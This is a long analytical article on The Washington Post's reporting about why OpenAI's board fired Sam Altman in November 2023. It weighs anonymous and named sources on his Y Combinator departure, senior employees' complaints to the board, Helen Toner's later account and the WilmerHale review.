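# The Washington Post's reporting on the firing of Sam Altman from OpenAI in November 2023

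## The firing, the missing explanation and the Post's first reports

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. The directors said publicly only that Altman had not been candid with them, and did not say about what. Reporters at several news organisations tried to find out more. Two of them, Nitasha Tiku and Elizabeth Dwoskin of The Washington Post, looked for an explanation in how Altman had treated the people he worked with at OpenAI and in an earlier job.

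### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs of its board. Funders had promised $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. That expectation proved naive, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. The work needed huge amounts of computing power, and nonprofits struggle to raise money on that scale. So in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, with their returns capped at 100 times what they put in.

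The nonprofit's directors controlled all of OpenAI, and their job was to advance its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any task a human can) benefits all of humanity. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board. A week before the firing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still presenting this arrangement as a selling point. According to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, he asked a conference in Paris whether people would rather get their technology from a nonprofit or from a for-profit company under one person's complete control, a dig at Mark Zuckerberg's Meta.

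In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The other three, the independent directors, held no equity in the company. They were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

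The board decided by majority, and bylaws from 2016 let a majority remove a director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Four of the six votes were therefore enough. The independent directors needed one of the executives to reach four, and Sutskever joined them. Newsday lists three other directors who had left earlier that year: the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink. Before they left, a majority would have taken five votes. Their seats stayed empty because the remaining directors could not agree on who should fill them, according to a New York Times report that the software developer Willison (2023) cited in *22nd November 2023*. The report described a board that had been feuding for more than a year.

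OpenAI has since made it harder to fire its chief executive. Shopifreaks (2026) reported that bylaws from October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors. It cited an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as Musk's expert in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

### Five days in November

On Thursday night, 16 November, one of Altman's co-founders texted him, asking him to join a video call the next day. By then, OpenAI had reportedly approached Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about taking over, according to the timeline in Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023). Altman joined the call at noon on Friday with every director except Brockman present, and Sutskever told him he was fired, according to Brockman's public account, relayed in O'Brien's *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*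 (2023). Brockman learned in a separate call shortly afterwards that he had lost his board seat. The directors wanted him to stay on as president, but he quit within hours. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had almost no warning.

By Saturday the directors were reportedly having second thoughts. On Sunday Altman returned to OpenAI's offices, wearing a guest badge, to negotiate his return as chief executive. Nadella reportedly mediated, with a 5 p.m. deadline for the directors to accept Altman's demands, which included a board seat for Microsoft, according to KTVZ. The talks broke down. That night the directors sent staff a memo standing by their decision, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out*. They also replaced Murati, the interim chief, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third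 chief executive in three days. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new research group at Microsoft, and Microsoft offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI.

On Monday 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reversed the firing. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the count at 747 by the end of the day. Sutskever also signed, and wrote on X, "I never intended to harm OpenAI." His change of mind was not enough to reverse the firing, because the three independent directors held a majority on the four-person board that remained after Altman and Brockman left.

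The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November in California, already the 22nd on the East Coast. Altman returned as chief executive under a new board. Its members were Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chairman, the economist Lawrence Summers, and D'Angelo, the only member kept from the old board. Neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back. Altman also agreed to an inquiry into what had happened, which the law firm WilmerHale finished in March 2024. Shear, whom Altman replaced after around 72 hours in charge, wrote that he was "deeply pleased" by the result, Fortune (2023) reported.

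### What the directors said, and what others said for them

The seven-paragraph announcement that OpenAI (2023) published on the day of the firing has two sentences on the reason and more on Murati's qualifications. The directors wrote that after a "deliberative review process" they had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered their work. They also said that they had lost confidence in him.

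The board did not say what Altman had misled it about or when, and it gave no examples. Nor did it say who had carried out the review or whether anyone had complained. The independent directors already had the Sutskever memo, a 52-page document on Altman's conduct, but the public did not know that. The charge concerned only what Altman told the directors, not what he told investors or regulators, and "not consistently candid" could cover anything from an outright lie to a habit of leaving things out.

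Companies usually announce an executive's departure with mild praise or a mention of family, so the blunt wording led many people to assume there was a major reason for the firing. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*, reported that an event organiser who had hosted Altman two days before the firing wrote that everyone wanted to know how much money OpenAI was burning. The prediction site Manifold Markets began taking bets on the cause. OpenAI declined to answer questions about the alleged lack of candour. OPB's *How OpenAI’s origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (2023) noted that a week after the firing, when Altman had returned as chief executive, the board had still not explained its decision.

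On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, who had no part in the decision, sent staff a memo that was the nearest thing to an official clarification. Axios obtained it and printed it in full in *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). Lightcap wrote that the firing had nothing to do with "malfeasance", or with how the company ran its finances and business or handled safety, security and privacy. He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board.

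If Lightcap was right, that rules out a good deal. But he was not a director, and his account was secondhand. He wrote in the same memo that the news had surprised management and that he and his colleagues had since questioned the board about it. He was also a manager with an anxious workforce to calm. His alternative to malfeasance, a breakdown in communication, was little more than the directors' own charge in softer words, without their claim that Altman was at fault.

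In the post announcing his appointment, which Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) reproduced, Shear said he had checked the directors' reasoning before taking the job, and that they had not removed Altman over any "specific disagreement on safety". He also promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days. Shear had publicly favoured slowing down work on advanced AI, so he had no obvious reason to play down a safety motive, which makes his denial more persuasive than Lightcap's. It is still secondhand, though, and the word "specific" leaves open the possibility that the directors had a general unease about safety that never led to a dispute over one decision.

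### The explanations in circulation

Both men were answering a story that had spread within hours of the firing. On Friday Bloomberg's *OpenAI Altman Ouster Followed Debates Between Altman, Board* (2023) cited a person with direct knowledge who said that Altman had clashed with directors, especially Sutskever, over how fast to develop AI, how to sell it and how to limit its potential harm. The Information reported that employees had also been arguing about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. It had a transcript of the staff meeting after the firing, where at least two employees asked Sutskever whether this was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". The transcript is good evidence of the mood at the meeting but weaker evidence of motive, because the idea that Sutskever had acted out of concern for safety was some employees' interpretation of the question.

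A second explanation was about money. The technology journalist Kara Swisher wrote on the first day that, as she understood it, supporters of OpenAI's profit-making side had fallen out with supporters of the nonprofit. OPB's unnamed sources described a dispute over "hasty commercialization". Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence* cited two people familiar with directors' thinking, who said some directors had come to see ChatGPT's success as at odds with building safe AI. The Atlantic published a long account along the same lines, which Willison (2023), in *20th November 2023*, took as strong support for the theory. The commercial explanation is hard to separate from the safety one, because the complaint in both is that Altman was releasing products too quickly.

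Bloomberg's article also included more ordinary grievances, which others tended to leave out when they repeated the story. About a month before the firing, Sutskever lost some of his responsibilities. He then appealed to the board and won over Toner and others. Altman was meanwhile trying to raise tens of billions of dollars from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds for a company to make AI chips. Bloomberg's source said that Sutskever and his allies resented Altman for using OpenAI's name to raise money, and worried that the new businesses might not be governed as OpenAI was.

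On 22 November, after Altman's return, Reuters reported another possible explanation in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023). Two unnamed people described a letter in which several staff researchers warned the board of a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The discovery was Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a system that could reportedly solve mathematics problems at about the level of a schoolchild. According to the version in The Jerusalem Post, the sources said the letter was one item in a longer list of grievances, and Reuters had been unable to see a copy. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* reported that a source later told The Verge, a technology news site, that the board had never received such a letter and that it had played no part in the firing.

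The plainest account had come out the day before, in Axios's *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023). A single source told Axios that a majority of the directors had slowly come to feel that they could not trust Altman to be fully candid with them. The source said that no one incident or great leap in AI capability had led to the firing. The source also connected the loss of trust to safety, saying the directors saw it as their main duty to make sure that OpenAI developed ever more capable technology safely, and felt they could not do that if they could not rely on what the chief executive told them. If that is right, lost trust and safety were not competing explanations, and Shear could truthfully deny a specific disagreement on safety even though the directors had safety very much in mind. This account fits the directors' own statement better than anything else published that week.

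### What an unnamed source can establish

However, being consistent with the statement is only weak evidence for the account, since anyone who had read the statement could have produced such an account. Axios described its source only as "a person familiar with the board's thinking".

A reporter who uses that phrase normally knows who the person is and has judged that he or she was in a position to know. The phrase therefore shows that on 21 November 2023 somebody with some access to the directors was giving this version of their reasons. The reader cannot tell whether the source was a director, a director's lawyer or a friend, or whether the source sat through the discussions or heard about them later. The source's interests are also hidden, and they mattered because the directors were under attack that week from investors and nearly all of OpenAI's employees. Anyone close to the directors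 had reason to make the decision sound considered, while Altman's allies had reason to make it sound reckless.

"The board's thinking" is also hard to describe because four people voted, and they may have had different reasons for reaching the same conclusion. Unlike the independent directors, Sutskever had lost responsibilities to a man he was in conflict with.

Reuters had two sources for the Q* letter and The Verge had one who disputed it, but the number of sources does not settle which report was right, since two people can both be repeating a third. In November 2023 the public had neither a copy of the letter, which would have shown that it existed, nor an on-the-record statement from a director about whether it arrived.

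### The Post's reporters

This account of The Washington Post's articles relies on other outlets' descriptions of them. The paper's first-day story, by Tiku and Gerrit De Vynck, reported the board's accusation that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. It also reported that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had called Altman a hero of his. When Microsoft hired Altman, the analyst Fred Havemeyer told the paper that Nadella had "pulled off a coup of his own".

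The Post offered its own explanation for the firing in two later articles. The first, which Tiku and Dwoskin published on November 22, was about how Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he led from 2014 to 2019. Paul Graham, one of Y Combinator's founders, had just publicly taken Altman's side by calling OpenAI's directors "misbehaving children". The second, which Tiku wrote alone and published on December 8, was about complaints that senior employees had made to the board about Altman. The Daily Beast attributed the report's central claim to two people with knowledge of the situation.

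## The report on Altman's departure from Y Combinator

Y Combinator (YC) gives new companies a small investment and about three months of coaching. Airbnb and Dropbox both went through the program. Altman was in the first group of founders it backed, in 2005, and in 2014 he took over as president from Graham, who had been something of a mentor to him. He gave up the presidency in March 2019. Somerville (2019), in *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator*, reported for Reuters that he would spend more time on artificial intelligence and stay on as YC's chairman. For years, hardly anyone in the press asked whether there were other reasons for his departure.

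### What the Post reported

Citing three people familiar with the matter, Tiku and Dwoskin reported that Graham had flown from the United Kingdom to San Francisco to dismiss Altman in person. Al-Sibai relayed this main claim for the news site Futurism in *This Apparently Wasn’t the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired*. Graham reportedly dismissed Altman because he put personal interests first. One of the Post's sources described a "school of loose management" that was "all about prioritizing what's in it for me".

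Whether the flight and the meeting happened is a question of fact, and three sources are better evidence than one. But all three were anonymous, which leaves the same doubts as with Axios's source on the directors' thinking. The motive is a judgement of Altman's character, and the quotation, at least as Al-Sibai gives it, does not refer to any specific action of his.

The Post's headline presented Altman's "polarizing past" as a hint at why the OpenAI board fired him. The three sources could not support that link, because they knew about YC in 2019 and nothing in the Futurism account suggests that they knew what OpenAI's directors were thinking four years later. The YC departure would help explain the firing only if the directors knew about it and gave it weight, or if Altman had behaved at OpenAI as the sources said he had at YC. The public had no good evidence for either in November 2023.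 Al-Sibai concluded more modestly that the firing at OpenAI was not unprecedented.

The directors had heard something about YC, since the Sutskever memo has a passage on it. This makes it more likely that the story played some part in their decision. It also makes the two episodes less useful as independent evidence about Altman, because directors who had heard that an earlier employer lost trust in him may have interpreted his later conduct with that in mind.

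Al-Sibai credited the Post with revealing the dismissal for the first time, but Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups and venture capital, had published a similar claim earlier. On the day OpenAI fired Altman, it quoted one source as saying that YC had asked him to leave because he was "too absentee", alongside an extract from its own 2021 article about what looked like "a real schism" at the firm. Absence is a different complaint from self-interest, although colleagues who resent a leader's absence may well come to suspect self-interest too.

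### Graham's version and the dates

In May 2024, shortly after Toner brought up Altman's time at YC in an interview, Graham denied that YC had fired Altman. *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man*, a Daring Fireball post by the technology writer John Gruber, reproduces his statement. Graham wrote that Altman ran both YC and OpenAI for several years. By his account, when OpenAI announced that it would have a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as chief executive, Livingston, Graham's wife and a YC co-founder, told Altman that if he was going to work there full-time, YC should find someone else to run it, and Altman agreed. "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other," Graham wrote, adding that the founders would have been just as content if Altman had found another chief executive for OpenAI and stayed at YC.

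Taken literally, Livingston's account gets the order of events wrong. YC announced on Friday 8 March 2019 that Altman was giving up the presidency. OpenAI (2019) announced its for-profit arm on Monday 11 March, and VentureBeat reported that Altman would be its chief executive and had stepped down at YC days earlier. Livingston cannot have been responding to a public announcement that came three days after YC's.

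The slip may not mean much, because Graham was writing five years later and may have used "announced" loosely, to mean that OpenAI had privately told its backers, who included Livingston. The plan was not new in 2019. Altman told a court in May 2026 that OpenAI's founders had argued with Musk in 2017 over control of a proposed for-profit subsidiary, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The two announcements came on either side of one weekend and look like parts of a single arrangement, which is roughly what Graham described. The dates don't show whether the new job was the only reason for the conversation.

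Graham's statement also omits what happened to Altman's titles. On 8 March, YC announced that "Sam is transitioning to Chairman of YC" (quoted in People Matters' *Silicon Valley Accelerator Y Combinator’s President Sam Altman to step down*) and promised that he would continue to share responsibility for the organisation's long-term success. On 20 May, Altman (2019) announced on YC's blog that Geoff Ralston, a YC partner for eight years, would succeed him as president. Altman wrote that he would "of course, remain an advisor" and did not mention being chairman.

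He did not become an adviser either. Lindsay Amos, YC's director of communications, told Newcomer that there had been "every intention" of giving him the role but that the plans never went ahead. The newsletter also found that Amos had edited Altman's Wikipedia entry in January 2020 to say that he was no longer affiliated with YC. She explained that she had updated such pages "to combat confusion".

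Within eleven months, Altman went from president of YC to having no role there, passing through two other titles that YC's blog had announced. If he had only needed to choose between two full-time jobs, he could have kept a part-time role at YC. A quarrel would explain why he did not, but he might also have let an advisory role lapse because he was a new chief executive with billions of dollars to raise.

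### The New Yorker's account

In April 2026 The New Yorker published a much less friendly explanation of Altman's departure. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz had spent more than a year and a half investigating him. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), their article described people close to Altman who privately doubted that he could be trusted to run OpenAI. Daring Fireball quotes the passage on YC at length.

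That passage begins with earlier events than Graham's statement. By 2018, Farrow and Marantz wrote, several YC partners were so frustrated with Altman's behaviour that they complained to Graham, and Graham and Livingston then apparently had a frank conversation with Altman. Afterwards Graham began telling people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice. Altman told some partners that he would resign as president and become chairman instead. YC's blog carried the sentence about the chairmanship for a few months before the firm changed it to say that Altman had "stepped away from any formal position at YC", and later deleted that too. As late as 2021, a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission listed him as YC's chairman.

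Altman disputes much of this. He has said in public and in depositions that YC never fired him. He told Farrow and Marantz that he had not resisted leaving and did not know about the 2021 filing until much later.

Farrow and Marantz wrongly place the chairman sentence in a May 2019 post. YC had already published it on 8 March, and Reuters reported the chairmanship that day. By 20 May Altman was publicly calling himself a future adviser, so he does not seem to have been trying hard to keep the chairmanship. The 2021 filing does suggest an effort to keep it, unless Altman is right that he was unaware of the filing.

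In the most damaging line, Farrow and Marantz wrote that Graham once told YC colleagues that, before Altman's removal, "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Graham replied on X that he remembered a YC partner telling him, after Altman had resigned, that the partner and some others had been unhappy with how Altman ran YC. He said he had told the partner that Altman had told the founders all the partners were happy, and so was "either out of touch or lying to us". Graham added that every YC president tends to say the partners are happy. Altman's successor had said it too and had also been mistaken, he wrote, and the founders had since learned to ask the partners themselves.

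Graham's version includes the word "lying," but only about one matter, the partners' happiness, and only as one of two possible explanations. His recollection is specific enough that the quotation could well have come from that conversation and changed somewhat in the retelling. It could also have come from a different conversation, since Farrow and Marantz refer to colleagues in the plural and Graham describes talking to one partner. Without a note made at the time, the public has a secondhand account of what Graham said and his denial that he meant it that way.

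### Where the accounts conflict

Everyone who has described the conversation says that YC's founders started it. The Post's sources named Graham. Graham names Livingston, and he told a journalist that if anyone "fired" Altman, she did. Farrow and Marantz report that the partners complained first and that both founders acted on the complaints. Altman's reported denials address whether YC fired him and whether he resisted, but not who raised the matter. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the founders did, though Altman's cheerful post of May 2019 gave no hint of this. If Livingston delivered the message, Graham's flight, the most vivid detail in the November report, matters much less, even if he made it.

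Nobody can test whether Altman could have stayed at YC, because he chose OpenAI. Graham may have been sincere in saying that YC would have kept him, but the founders risked little by making the offer if they already knew which job he preferred. Farrow and Marantz wrote that Graham has been "unambiguous" in private that Altman was removed because the partners mistrusted him. If they did, they would hardly have welcomed him back as full-time president.

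They wrote that their conversations with several YC founders and partners, and materials from the time, all indicate that the parting was "not entirely mutual". This is a weaker claim than saying Altman was removed, and it would be true even in Graham's own account, in which the founders made Altman choose between the two jobs he had been doing.

The dispute over motive depends partly on when Graham learned that the partners were unhappy. By his account, he seems to have heard this only after Altman resigned. If so, what he heard cannot have been the reason Livingston spoke to Altman. In The New Yorker's account, partners had complained to Graham by 2018, and the frank conversation followed. A dated email from a partner to Graham would largely settle the question. Farrow and Marantz may have one among their materials, but the passage does not describe those materials.

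The proposed motives also overlap more than the argument about them suggests. Anyone running two organisations will be absent from one of them much of the time, so the complaint Newcomer reported, that Altman was too absentee, fits Graham's account of a choice between jobs. It would also have given the partners a real grievance. The Post's allegation that Altman ran YC with personal benefit in mind goes further than either account, and it relies on anonymous sources. Some of them may have later talked to The New Yorker, in which case its article corroborates the Post's less than it appears to.

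Graham has given two reasons for rejecting the word "fired". He told Farrow and Marantz that the founders "didn't have the legal power to fire anyone" and could only "apply moral pressure", and he told a journalist that the word would be wrong because Altman agreed immediately. The first reason is fair if "fired" means dismissed by someone with the authority to do so. The second reason is weak, because executives often agree at once when the people who gave them the job tell them it is over, and others still say that they were fired. It also conflicts with The New Yorker's report that Graham was complaining at the time about Altman's resistance.

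Graham was in a position to know, and his on-the-record statement establishes that the founders told Altman he could not run YC while working full-time at OpenAI. Saying that Altman was "fired" goes further than that, while the phrase readers saw in 2019, "stepped down", omitted the founders' role.

### The money in the background

Much of the case against "fired" depends on Graham's statements, and Graham probably has a financial interest in OpenAI, as YC certainly does. The best evidence of YC's interest is Altman's testimony on 12 May 2026, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Bloomberg reported that he confirmed holding an indirect interest in OpenAI through YC. He had also acknowledged this in June 2023, when an interviewer at a technology conference asked whether he would profit from OpenAI's success. According to Fortune (2023), he answered that he held no stake and stood to gain only an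 "immaterial" amount through his YC investment.

The size of YC's holding is much less certain. Gruber (2026) heard from an unnamed person who knows several OpenAI investors that it is about 0.6 per cent, which would be worth just over $5 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. He then wrote that Graham personally has billions of dollars at stake. Even if the figure is right, that does not follow, because the holding belongs to YC. Graham and Livingston are two of its four founding partners, and Gruber does not establish how much of the holding would come to them. His main complaint is that a journalist who quotes Graham as a character witness for Altman ought to mention the connection, and this does not depend on the exact sum.

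The interest gives Graham a reason to want OpenAI's chief executive to look good, and YC was already linked to OpenAI when he publicly sided with Altman in November 2023. It explains what he wrote in 2026 less well. He said then that he kept correcting the story not to defend Altman but because "it's so annoying to read false accounts of my own actions". Daring Fireball points out that in that week's corrections he never called Altman honest or trustworthy, which an investor protecting a stake could easily have done. Graham also has a reputation to protect, because he handed YC to Altman in 2014, and if he had to take it back five years later because the partners could not trust Altman, that reflects badly on his own judgement.

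## The report on senior employees' complaints to the board

The article Tiku published on 8 December was about OpenAI and people who had spoken to its directors shortly before the firing, which makes it much more directly relevant to the decision than anything that happened at Y Combinator. Its main claims came from two unnamed people "familiar with the board's thinking", and Axios had described its source in nearly the same words in November.

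### What the Post reported

In autumn 2023 a small number of senior leaders, including key figures and managers of large teams, went to the board with concerns about Altman, according to the extract in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Leaders Warned of Abusive Behavior before Sam Altman’s Firing*. The Post's sources said these leaders had called Altman psychologically abusive, blamed him for chaos and delays in parts of the company, and accused him of setting employees against each other.

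Several employees told the board they were afraid of retaliation. One said Altman became hostile after hearing critical feedback and then undermined that employee within their own team. This is the most specific incident in the extract, which gives no name or date for it.

According to the sources, the complaints led the directors to review Altman's conduct. They weighed the devotion he inspired in parts of the company against the risk of losing important leaders who found him toxic to deal with. The board's announcement had mentioned a "deliberative review process" without describing it, and The Post gave some idea of what the directors had considered. The sources called the complaints a major factor in the firing, but not the only one. The directors had already been debating whether they could hold Altman accountable, and the complaints resembled some of their own dealings with him, although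 the directors did not call his behaviour abuse.

Someone close to the directors could know what the employees had alleged and how much it counted in the decision, but might know little about whether Altman had behaved that way. The December report is therefore fairly good evidence of the board's reasons and much weaker evidence of how Altman treated people. The extract includes a comment by Altman on X about "real misunderstandings between me and members of the board", which he said it was important to learn from. He neither admitted nor denied the employees' allegations in that comment.

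The Post's sources also said that several directors thought Altman had lied to them while campaigning to remove Toner from the board. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) recounts that Toner had co-published a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, an online post that examines her later claims one by one, compares other publications' accounts of the episode. The New York Times reported that Altman had told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner removed, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal's sources said only that he had left one director with a misleading impression of another's view.

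The difference matters because careless wording can create a misleading impression, but inventing a statement about McCauley's wishes would be lying. All these accounts relied on unnamed sources. The same post points out that those sources could conceivably have been just two people, Toner and McCauley.

### From safety to supervision

After leaving the board, Toner wrote on X that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work. The day before the Post's December report, she told The Wall Street Journal that the firing was about trust and not AI safety, but she would not discuss the details, Fortune reported. The Post published some of those details, and also reported that the directors had acted at least partly because they felt Altman's behaviour would make it impossible to oversee him.

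The employees' complaints bear directly on whether the directors could supervise Altman, which depended on what he and the people under him told them. Directors who do not work at a company learn about it mostly from its executives, and executives who fear retaliation are less likely to report problems. Outsiders could not see what the directors were told. If the firing had been over safety, the main question would have been whether Altman was developing and releasing AI too quickly, and outsiders could have formed a view on that from the products.

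The two explanations still overlap because, according to Axios's source in November, the directors felt they could not look after safety unless they could trust what Altman told them. Toner later gave an example, saying that on several occasions Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible for directors to know how well those processes were working. She did not say which processes or what was inaccurate. The allegation of psychological abuse is less tied to AI, since the directors of any company would have had to take it seriously.

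### Pressure to sign the letter

The complaints seemed at odds with the letter demanding Altman's return, which nearly all of OpenAI's employees had signed. The Post reported two pressures on employees to sign, according to The Daily Beast's *Senior OpenAI Leaders Claimed Sam Altman Was ‘Psychologically Abusive’ Before Ouster*. On the anonymous forum app Blind, users identified as current employees described social pressure. Experienced employees also had a financial reason, because Altman's departure might have stopped them from selling their stock. A sale planned for the following months valued the company at $86 billion, according to Zeff (2024), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*.

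In her May 2024 interview, Toner also cited fear. She said employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics, and that those who had bad experiences with him found it hard to speak up once colleagues began calling for his return. She also said staff had been led to believe that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately with a new board of his choosing.

These pressures make the letter a poor measure of what employees thought of Altman. But they do not show that many employees shared the senior leaders' complaints. Nobody knows how many signers felt pushed, and employees who wanted to sell stock could also have sincerely wanted Altman back.

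The signatories also gave their own reason, complaining that the directors had never produced "any written evidence" for their allegations despite many requests. The independent directors had the Sutskever memo by then and, by Toner's account, documents from executives as well. Most of the staff could not have known what was in them. The directors never presented the case against Altman to the employees, so the employees never had the chance to reject it.

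### Toner's interview

Toner was the first person to support the December report's central claim under her own name, in a 28 May 2024 episode of the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that the directors had a series of conversations with executives, mostly in October 2023. In these, two executives began to describe experiences with Altman that they had not felt comfortable sharing before. They said that they could not trust him and that he was creating a toxic atmosphere. "They used the phrase 'psychological abuse,'" Toner said. They also said that he was the wrong person to lead the company to artificial general intelligence and that there was no point in giving him feedback. They sent the directors "screenshots and documentation" of some instances in which, they said, he had lied or been manipulative. In *Ex-OpenAI board member provides her first detailed account of CEO ouster*, Tong wrote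 that, by Toner's account, these complaints were one catalyst for the firing.

As a director, Toner knew firsthand that executives had made these complaints to the board, but her account of what Altman had done to the executives is secondhand. The headline on Zeff's article obscures this difference by reporting Toner as saying that Altman "created a culture of 'psychological abuse'", when she had attributed the phrase to the executives.

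Her May 2024 interview may also add less to the December report than it seems to, because she may have been one of the Post's two sources. If she was, the interview revealed the name of an existing witness rather than adding a new one. The screenshots could have settled more, but she did not release them.

Toner's account differs a little from the Post's. The Post reported in December that senior leaders had approached the board. Toner described conversations in which two executives "suddenly" opened up, but she did not say who had started them. By then several news organisations had identified the two as Murati and Sutskever. Murati's lawyer had denied that she approached the board to get Altman fired, and Sutskever's lawyer had denied that he approached it at all. Toner said the two executives had since tried to minimise what they had told the directors.

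*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* is sceptical of such complaints in general, arguing that at almost any large company a journalist could find five employees willing to say anonymously that the chief executive is manipulative or has created a toxic culture. That is a fair warning about words like "toxic", but it is a weaker objection to what Toner described, because telling a company's directors that its chief executive should go, and sending them documents, is much riskier than talking anonymously to a reporter.

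The same post gives more weight to named testimony and quotes Geoffrey Irving, who worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years. Irving wrote that Altman was always nice to him but had lied to him on various occasions, and had been "deceptive, manipulative, and worse to others". Irving's claim that Altman lied to him, at least, is firsthand.

Toner gave other examples of Altman keeping things from the board. She said the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT on Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies. Altman answered that ChatGPT had been a low-key release based on a model already available for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about release plans. OpenAI said it had temporarily put the fund in his name because that was quickest, and that he had no financial interest in it. Altman said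 he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection overall.

These answers are plausible, but Toner said that Altman could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for any single case. After years of such cases, she said, all four directors who fired him had concluded that they could not believe what he told them. A pattern like that may be clear to people who lived through it, but it is hard to convey to outsiders with a few examples that each have an answer.

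She also said the alleged lies about her position came in late October 2023, when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing Altman. If that is right, his attempt to remove her did not start the discussion, though it gave her a personal stake in its outcome.

### What she said about Loopt

Toner then said that YC had fired Altman, but she credited this to reporting published since November, so she was repeating the claim in the Post's first article, not confirming it. She said of Loopt, his first company and a location-sharing social network, that "apparently the management team went to the board there twice" and asked it to fire him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior".

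Some later summaries wrongly have Toner saying that Loopt fired Altman, though Zeff reported her words correctly. Her source seems to have been a Wall Street Journal article of December 2023, which attributed the story to people familiar with the matter. According to the Journal, a group of senior employees twice urged Loopt's board to dismiss Altman, and the board, with support from investors at the venture capital firm Sequoia, kept him until the company was sold in 2012. Toner's "management team" slightly overstates the Journal's "group of senior employees". The story became public more than a month after OpenAI fired Altman, and her use of "apparently" suggests that she knew it only from the press, so there is no good reason to think it influenced the directors' decision.

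### The WilmerHale review and Taylor's reply

The podcast included a response from Bret Taylor, the chairman of OpenAI's new board, who said he was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". He said the WilmerHale review had found that the old board did not fire Altman because it thought OpenAI's products were unsafe or insecure, or because the company was moving too fast. Nor, he said, was the reason OpenAI's finances or anything it had told investors, customers or partners.

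Toner herself had said much the same about safety and the pace of development. Taylor's list does not cover what executives told the directors about Altman's treatment of them, or what Altman told the directors, so every item on it could be correct without contradicting Toner's main claims.

The review had begun on the day the December report came out. OpenAI (2023) announced on 8 December that Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had interviewed several firms and selected two WilmerHale lawyers. The search must have started earlier, so the shared date is probably a coincidence. Over the next three months, the lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

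The summary that OpenAI published in March 2024 attributed the firing to a "breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman. WilmerHale found that the directors' announcement had accurately given their reasons, but that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns. This makes the "deliberative review process" sound much less thorough than the phrase suggests, and the review of Altman's conduct that the Post described may not have gone far beyond the directors' own discussions. Taylor was kinder to the old directors, telling reporters that the review had concluded that "the board acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). The published summary does not include that finding.

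WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A board may be entitled to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to, so the two findings are consistent. They do not clear Altman of what the employees alleged.

According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the directors had expected the firing to ease "internal management challenges". That fits the December report, although the phrase could cover many other things. The summary does not mention psychological abuse, retaliation or the campaign against Toner, and it includes no finding on whether Altman lied or whether the directors were right to stop trusting him. WilmerHale also examined management issues that people had brought to the old board. These may well have included the complaints, but OpenAI did not say what the firm concluded about them.

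OpenAI published no full written report. Toner and McCauley objected to this in The Economist, though as directors they had explained their own decisions even less. Companies often keep such inquiries private, and the new directors, who knew the findings, unanimously backed Altman. Their support is some evidence that they knew of nothing they considered disqualifying. But they had just seen nearly the whole workforce threaten to leave over his dismissal, which gave them a strong reason to keep him even if some of the complaints were true.

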